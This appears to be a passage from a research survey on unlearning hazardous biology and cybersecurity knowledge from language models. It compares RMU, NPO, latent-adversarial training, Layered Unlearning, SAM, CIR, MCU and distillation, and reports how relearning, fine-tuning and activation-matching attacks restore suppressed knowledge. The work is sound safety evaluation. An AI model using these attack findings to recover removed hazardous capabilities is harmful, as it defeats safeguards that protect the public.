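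RMU's resistance to unrelated tasks seems to conflict with the result from Łucki and colleagues, who reversed most of RMU's effect with ten samples from harmless biology papers. The choice of data could explain the difference. RMU's retain term holds activations on harmless text in place, so an RMU model should process a maths problem much as the original did, and learning to solve it creates little pressure to undo the shift on hazardous text. Harmless biology is closer to the forget set. Li and colleagues found that RMU also damaged ordinary virology, so a biology paper probably triggers some of the same shift, and the model has to reduce that shift to predict the paper better. NPO's suppression seems to be spread through the whole network, so almost any fine-tuning could disturb it.

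This explanation fits the failure of gibberish, although that test used gradient ascent. The explanation isn't established, because the studies of RMU also used different models and training settings. Fine-tuning separate copies of one RMU model on equal amounts of mathematics and harmless biology would test it directly.

The benchmark tests twelve methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including RMU-LAT, which it calls RMU+LAT. Most methods designed for robustness resisted attacks better than their plain counterparts, but Fan and colleagues found no consistent improvement of RMU-LAT over RMU. Before any attack, 21% of RMU-LAT's free-text answers still contained the correct answer, compared with 16% for RMU and 70% for the original model. They suggest that latent adversarial training protects a model only close to the perturbations it trained against, citing the irregular shape of RMU-LAT's loss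 around its trained weights. Their relearning attack trains on the forget set itself, and they don't compare the results with a model that never knew the material, so the attack can't measure how much RMU-LAT had deleted.

### Models that never read the material

A control for hazardous knowledge has to be a model pretrained without it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on unfiltered data. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents. A weaker filter let some documents back into the last stage of training if a classifier labeled them harmless.

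The filtered models scored well above 25% on WMDP's biology questions:

| Training data | All 1,273 questions (%) | 405 questions with shortcuts (%) | Other 868 questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |

The questions with shortcuts are those that three larger models all answered correctly from the options alone. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the whole benchmark. General biology knowledge probably helps too, and the filter may have missed some documents. Whatever the reasons, a model with little or no hazardous knowledge can score about 40%. Its recovery rate, calculated against the unfiltered model before any retraining, would be 76%.

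An unlearned model that scores 27% on these questions has lost or stopped using hazardous knowledge as well as the shortcuts and general biology that a filtered model still uses. If fine-tuning then raises its score to 40%, the model may have regained only the shortcuts and general biology.

RMU-LAT's 43% after relearning from two passages is therefore weaker evidence of hidden hazardous knowledge than its 18-point gain suggests. GA-LAT's 55% is harder to explain this way. The reference is only a rough one for both models, because they started from Zephyr-7B, which scores about 10 points higher than the unfiltered model and may be better at guessing.

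The filtered models also learned the missing knowledge slowly. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for two passes over the whole biology forget set, about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The models still showed substantial resistance, even though the set includes papers that the benchmark's writers used as sources for their questions. The forget-set attack on RMU in Qwen2.5-14B used only 400 passages, as many as the filtered models saw in their first 25 steps. A larger and better-trained model may learn faster, but so little text is unlikely to have taught it most of what it knew after the attack.

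### A latent-adversarial method beside a filtered model

O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, which Che and colleagues tested as Representation Rerouting. It trains the model so that its activations on the forget set lie at right angles to the original ones. A latent-adversarial version, CB+LAT, adds perturbations at six layers, with four search steps per update. O'Brien and colleagues applied both methods to the unfiltered model, so the filtered models provide a comparison with the same architecture trained on hardly any of the hazardous material.

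Fine-tuning all of these models on Wikipedia text didn't change the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, with or without the adversary. The text evidently couldn't teach the hazardous material to a model that lacked it, so whatever hazardous knowledge the CB+LAT model regained must already have been in its weights.

If an unlearned model's multiple-choice score rises only to the filtered models' level, the model may have regained only shortcuts and general biology. The team therefore also used a harder version of the benchmark, in which a model rates each answer without seeing the others. Filtered models score at chance on this version, so a rise there is better evidence of knowledge.

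Training on Wikipedia undid circuit breaking, while training on maths and film reviews barely affected RMU. The difference between the two methods might explain this, but Wikipedia also covers some biology, which would fit the explanation about related text.

Another test shows that this training can create a block even where there is little knowledge to delete. The team gave models 1,000 biology questions together with a passage that contained the answer. Filtered models did well, since they could find the answer in the passage. After circuit breaking, with or without the adversary, they did badly on the same task. They had little hazardous knowledge to lose, so the training must have impaired their use of text on the subject. Because plain circuit breaking had this effect too, the adversary can't be the sole cause.

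### The held-out test for latent-adversarial models

None of these four studies unlearned a set of independent facts with a latent adversary, retrained the model on some of them and scored it on the rest. AdvNPO and NPO would be a good pair for this test because their losses can change every layer. Researchers would stop both methods at the same score on the forgotten facts, then retrain the resulting models on the same $T$ until accuracy on $V$ stopped rising. They would retrain a filtered model the same way. Ideally, they would also apply each unlearning method to copies of the filtered model before retraining them, to show how much damage the unlearning does by itself.

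WMDP would make this test imprecise. Only 13 points separate the unfiltered model from the strongly filtered one, and with 400 held-out questions the difference between two models has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Invented facts would work better. Researchers could scatter them through one model's pretraining data and leave them out of a control model's. The facts would be independent of one another, the first model would have learned them in pretraining, and the control would know none of them.

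If the AdvNPO model recovered as much knowledge as the NPO model, the adversary would not have increased deletion. If the NPO model recovered knowledge and the AdvNPO model stayed level with the control, deletion would be the more likely explanation, but the AdvNPO model might instead have learned to suppress the knowledge in a way that training on other facts doesn't undo.

The test with frozen layers could check for this. Researchers would teach a model facts in its lower half, freeze that half, and run AdvNPO on the upper half, adding the perturbation there too. The facts would still be in the frozen weights. If retraining on $T$ couldn't recover them, then its failure to recover facts from an ordinary AdvNPO model would not be evidence of deletion.

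## Why unlearned knowledge comes back, and what makes its return harder

Retraining an unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts often brings back others that the training text doesn't contain. Researchers have offered three explanations. A single suppressing mechanism may cover many facts, so that weakening it for some brings back the rest. Unlearning may leave the weights at a point where small changes undo it. Or unlearning may mainly alter the parts of the model's representations that many subjects share, which fine-tuning on related text can repair. Each explanation has led to a method for making knowledge harder to recover. The experiments described here all start from plain unlearning methods, so applying their results to latent-adversarial training is an inference.

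### One inhibitor for many facts

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, suggest that unlearning adds an inhibitor, a mechanism that suppresses the model's knowledge in certain contexts. The shared threshold in the earlier toy model is a simple example. If one inhibitor covers the whole forget set, fine-tuning on any part of the set weakens it for the rest. Knowledge should be harder to restore if several inhibitors cover different facts, because fine-tuning would bring back only the facts whose inhibitors it weakened.

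Layered Unlearning is designed to create such a model. It splits the forget set at random into folds, say A, B and C. It first unlearns A while training the model to keep B and C. It then unlearns A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearns all three. To forget A while still answering questions about B, the model needs an inhibitor specific to A. The later stages should add one that covers A and B, and another that covers all three.

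Fine-tuning on B should therefore weaken the two inhibitors that cover B. C would come back, because only the last inhibitor covers it, but A would stay suppressed by the inhibitor that covers only A. Fine-tuning on A should weaken all three inhibitors and bring back A, B and C.

Qian and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B with WMDP, using RMU as the unlearning method at each stage. They fine-tuned the model on one fold, either as multiple-choice questions or as ordinary text, then tested it on the other two. The table gives accuracy in percent.

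| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | RMU, questions | Layered RMU, questions | RMU, text | Layered RMU, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 41 | 40 | 45 | 49 |
| A | C | 45 | 50 | 49 | 54 |
| B | A | 41 | 31 | 48 | 44 |
| B | C | 46 | 50 | 48 | 54 |
| C | A | 43 | 26 | 50 | 36 |
| C | B | 39 | 34 | 44 | 42 |

Fine-tuning on questions gave the predicted pattern. Relearning fold B raised the layered model's accuracy to 50% on C but only 31% on A, and relearning C left A at about chance. Relearning A brought back both B and C, so the protection depends on which facts the attacker has.

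Fine-tuning on text about fold B weakened the protection, and the layered model then scored 44% on fold A, only 4 points below ordinary RMU. Unless the folds overlap, the knowledge of A must still have been in the weights. Layered Unlearning had hidden it behind an extra inhibitor. Fine-tuning only on questions would have missed most of this knowledge, and Deeb and Roger acknowledged this weakness of the held-out-facts test.

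Layering worked differently with SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO. It lowered average accuracy on the untrained folds from 51% to 42%, protected the folds in both directions, and worked as well against relearning from text as from questions. Qian and colleagues found a similar two-way effect in a one-layer transformer trained on sequences of three tokens. Relearning one of two forgotten tasks raised accuracy on the other by 43 points after ordinary unlearning, compared with 17 points after Layered Unlearning. The method needs careful tuning at every stage, and the model must distinguish every pair of folds, which limits how many folds are practical.

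Latent-adversarial training has no comparable step that separates facts from one another. If one direction in the activations switches off a shared inhibitor, as direction ablation did with RMU, a latent adversary should find that direction easily. Training against it could lead the model to build several inhibitors or just strengthen the existing one. If it only strengthens the existing one, fine-tuning on a few facts would still bring back the rest. RMU-LAT's recovery from two passages is consistent with this. Researchers could check by comparing how far relearning spreads from one fold to another in models trained with and without the adversary.

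### Weights at a sharp minimum

A model can have a low unlearning loss at its final weights even though the loss rises steeply nearby. A few steps of fine-tuning would then be enough to undo the unlearning. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, address this with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an existing training method that looks for weights surrounded by a flat region of the loss. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be an unlearning loss that is low when the model seems to have forgotten. SAM solves

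$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}\mathcal{L}(\theta+\epsilon).$$

In each step, the training program moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, which is the direction that best restores the knowledge. It computes the gradient there, returns to the original weights and applies that gradient to them. For small $\rho$, the highest loss nearby is about

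$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\rho\,\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\rVert,$$

so SAM favours weights where the loss is low and the slope is gentle.

This works like latent-adversarial training, except that the adversary perturbs the weights instead of the activations. It can therefore directly change the weights that block the knowledge, which a latent perturbation leaves unchanged. But the same weight perturbation has to work for many texts, whereas a latent perturbation can be different for each one.

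A small invented example shows that a model can resist latent perturbations without resisting weight changes, or the reverse. Suppose a model stores an answer as $s=\pm1$ and multiplies it by a weight $g=2$, so the logit is $z=gs$ and the model gives the right answer a probability of 88%. If unlearning sets $g$ to zero and leaves $s$ alone, no push on $s$ can bring out the answer, but changing the weight back to 2 restores it completely. If unlearning instead sets $s$ to zero and leaves $g$ alone, no change to $g$ can recover the answer. A push of 1 on $s$ in the right direction makes the model 88% confident again, but only because the push supplies the answer. The model that resists every perturbation of $s$ is therefore the one that still stores the answer.

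RMU-LAT gives reason to doubt that the benefit carries over. Fan, Wang and colleagues found that the loss around its trained weights was irregular, which suggests that training against activation perturbations hadn't flattened the loss there.

Flatness can protect a model only near its trained weights, and an attacker can keep fine-tuning until the model leaves that region. SAM should therefore delay relearning more than it limits what the model eventually recovers. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) found something similar in small models that had unlearned either Korean or multiplication and division. Models unlearned with SAM lost much of their robustness as relearning attacks became stronger, up to 500 steps.

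The benefit was inconsistent in a later comparison. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) added SAM to six unlearning set-ups on Llama-3.1-8B and tested each on WMDP biology, WMDP cybersecurity and the Years facts. They retrained each model on 80% of the forgotten facts and tested it on the rest. One set-up has identical results to the last digit on two datasets, which is probably a copying error. In the other 16 comparisons, SAM lowered accuracy after relearning 12 times and raised it slightly 4 times. Half of the 12 improvements were smaller than 1.5 points. The largest was 14.6 points on biology, but MMLU also fell by 6.5 points.

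### Changes to what many facts share

A model can become less likely to name Paris as the capital of France by losing that fact or by losing some of its understanding of the word "capital". Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, compared the weight updates for two sentences and found that unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" disrupted "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. Most of the update evidently acted on what the sentences have in common.

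Sondej and Yang argue that this is why unlearning is so easy to reverse. An attacker's text contains the same general concepts, so fine-tuning on it repairs them, and the specific facts become usable again. If they are right, unlearning should be reversible when it damages other knowledge and last when it doesn't. They ran the same fine-tuning attack after 50 unlearning runs. The attack never restored accuracy above its level at the point during unlearning when the loss on the retain set first rose by 0.1%. They chose that threshold by trial and error, so it may not hold for other models or data.

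Xiao and colleagues looked for the same effect in the activations. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first few directions, which they call dominant components, account for most of the variation. They call the many others minor components. Several kinds of plain unlearning, including GA, NPO and RMU, changed activations mostly along the dominant components. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change along those components, but much less of the change along the minor ones.

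From a simplified, linear model of training, Xiao and colleagues derive the share of the change along component $k$ that relearning reverses in $T$ steps:

$$\text{share reversed}\approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that component and $c$ is a constant. By the time an attack has reversed 90% of the change along one component, it will have reversed only about 2% along a component with a hundredth of the variance. But a hundred times as many steps would reverse 90% there as well, so the formula predicts slow recovery, not permanent loss. They offer a separate argument for why longer attacks might still fail. Minor components differ so much from one text to the next that the gradients from related texts tend to cancel out.

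Collapse of Irrelevant Representations, or CIR, keeps the shared components out of the weight updates. For one weight matrix, the usual update multiplies the activation $a$ that enters it by the gradient $g$ at its output. CIR first removes the average and the dominant components from both. If $P_a$ and $P_g$ stand for these removals, the update is

$$\Delta W=-\eta\,(P_g g)(P_a a)^{\top}.$$

For another text with activation $a'$, the update changes the output at this point in proportion to $(P_a a)\cdot a'$. If $a'$ contains only components that CIR has removed, this product is zero and the output does not change. Sondej and Yang removed 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients. They combined CIR with a loss called MLP breaking, which pushes the MLP modules' outputs on forget-set text towards right angles to the original outputs.

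Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) changes the loss instead of the update. It removes the average and dominant components from the activations before computing the loss, so changes along the dominant components no longer reduce it. The forget-set term of RMU, for example, becomes $\lVert P h-c\,u\rVert^2$, where $P$ removes those components. Xiao and colleagues tested the two techniques separately and together. The table gives accuracy before and after retraining on the other facts.

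| Method | Biology, unlearned (%) | Biology, relearned (%) | Cyber, unlearned (%) | Cyber, relearned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0 | – | 57.6 | – |
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.0 | 48.7 | 28.8 | 53.9 |
| RMU + CIR | 27.9 | 47.6 | 28.0 | 50.5 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 32.2 | 39.5 | 31.7 | 43.3 |
| MLP breaking | 29.9 | 58.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP breaking + MCU | 29.1 | 57.5 | 26.0 | 52.0 |
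| MLP breaking + CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP breaking + CIR + SAM | 25.9 | 31.4 | 26.2 | 28.5 |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8 | 26.4 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

These scores are the average probability that the model gives to the right letter, so they aren't directly comparable with the WMDP scores in earlier tables. They also come from only about 29 biology and 41 cyber questions, a fifth of the 144 and 203 in the filtered benchmark.

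Even so, adding CIR to MLP breaking cut accuracy after relearning by 29 points on biology and 19 on cybersecurity, which is too large an effect to be noise. MCU without CIR lowered accuracy by at most 4 points on these two subjects, although it did better on the Years facts, where it lowered RMU's accuracy from 64.3% to 54.9%. Adding MCU to MLP breaking with CIR lowered accuracy by a further 3 points on biology and 6 on cybersecurity. Replacing MCU with SAM in that combination worked slightly better on cybersecurity and worse on biology.

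The methods also did different amounts of damage before the attack. MLP breaking without CIR raised the loss on Wikipedia text by 36% in the biology run and 13% in the cybersecurity run, compared with 0.1% with CIR. Xiao and colleagues therefore tested MCU by comparing saved models that had nearly the same accuracy after unlearning and similar Wikipedia losses. Adding MCU to MLP breaking and CIR lowered accuracy after relearning from 38.9% to 32.6% on cybersecurity and from 29.6% to 25.4% on biology. Removing random or less dominant components instead of the dominant ones gave almost no benefit, which supports the explanation.

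The abstract of the CIR paper makes a much stronger claim, that CIR reduced accuracy after an attack over 30 times as much as the best baseline, circuit breaking. No method can lower accuracy by much more than 40 points before reaching chance, so the baseline can't have lowered it by much more than one point. Dividing by such a small number makes the ratio very sensitive to noise. The stopping rules also differed. Sondej and Yang stopped CIR when the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1% but let the baselines reach 3%, because none lowered accuracy by more than a point within the stricter limit.

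Xiao and colleagues also tried an attack on the activations, in which an attacker with access to the original model trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's MLP activations on 80% of the forgotten facts. On the remaining cyber facts, a model unlearned with gradient ascent recovered to 58.6%, slightly above the original score. The model unlearned with MLP breaking, CIR and MCU scored 28.7% on the same facts and 28.0% on biology.

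Deletion would produce results this close to chance, and they are far better than those Deeb and Roger found for earlier methods. But CIR is built to make changes specific to each fact, and a test on held-out facts is least reliable for such changes. It would also be useful to train the CIR model on the held-out facts themselves and see whether it learns them faster than a model that never knew them.

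Latent-adversarial training does nothing to keep updates away from shared components. It still multiplies activations by gradients, but with a perturbation present. The small MMLU losses of GA-LAT and RMU-LAT suggest that their updates also affected general knowledge. Both methods were trained on whole documents, which may have made this worse. Sondej and Yang instead wrote three short sentences per fact and found that leaving out unnecessary text greatly reduced the damage. Since CIR works with any unlearning loss, researchers could add it to GA-LAT or AdvNPO and test whether the adversary still helps once the shared components are removed from the updates.

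### Leaving the old weights behind

Distillation avoids having to find hidden knowledge in the old weights. It trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities. A student that starts from random weights can learn only what those outputs reveal, so it shouldn't acquire knowledge that unlearning has kept out of the teacher's outputs, even if the teacher's weights still contain it.

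Lee and colleagues first showed why matching outputs isn't enough when the student starts from the old weights. They trained one small model on English and Korean text, and another of the same size on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs on both languages until the difference was close to zero, so that on that text it behaved as if it had never learned Korean. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. They found the same pattern when the knowledge to be forgotten was multiplication and division.

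Most relearning experiments lack a control like the English-only model. The attack was also strong, because it trained on about 8 million tokens of Korean and the researchers reported the most successful of ten learning rates at each point.

A developer normally doesn't have a model that never saw the unwanted material, so Lee and colleagues replaced that teacher with an unlearned one. The three unlearning methods they tried were RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and MaxEnt, which pushes the model's predictions on forget-set text towards uniform probabilities. With every method, the freshly initialised student relearned more slowly than its teacher, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. RMU gave the weakest result on arithmetic. Its teacher still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems it should have forgotten, and only 62% of the addition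 and subtraction problems it should still have been able to solve. The MaxEnt teacher solved 1.3% and 80%. Lee and colleagues suggest that the student's robustness depends on how well the teacher separates what it should forget from what it should keep.

Training a student from scratch costs about as much as pretraining. Their cheaper version, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model with weights

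$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard. Distillation then repairs the damage until the student performs at least 95% as well as the teacher on the retained material, or until it has gone through the pretraining data once. A larger $\alpha$ made relearning harder but took more training. Korean became noticeably harder to relearn at $\alpha=0.2$, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data for 60% to 80% of the computing cost. It required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires someone to classify all of it.

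The evidence on hazardous knowledge is weaker. On Gemma-2-2B, UNDO made the WMDP material harder to relearn after both MaxEnt and RMU, but MMLU fell by 4.88 points on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they trained the student too little, on text equal to 0.015% of the original pretraining data. They also used $\alpha=0.25$ and $\beta=0$, which multiplies every weight by 0.75 and adds no noise. This destroys no information, because dividing the weights by 0.75 restores the old model. If the student lost any hazardous knowledge, it did so during the short distillation that followed, so this experiment provides much less evidence about deletion than the ones with fresh students.

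Distillation could make latent-adversarial unlearning useful even if the unlearning only hides knowledge. A student model learns to copy its teacher's outputs, and the adversary's clearest benefit is to outputs. GA-LAT scored lower than GA on hazardous biology and kept more general ability, which should make it the better teacher. Distilling both into fresh students and then fine-tuning the students on the forget set would show whether that advantage survives, with a model trained on filtered data as the control.
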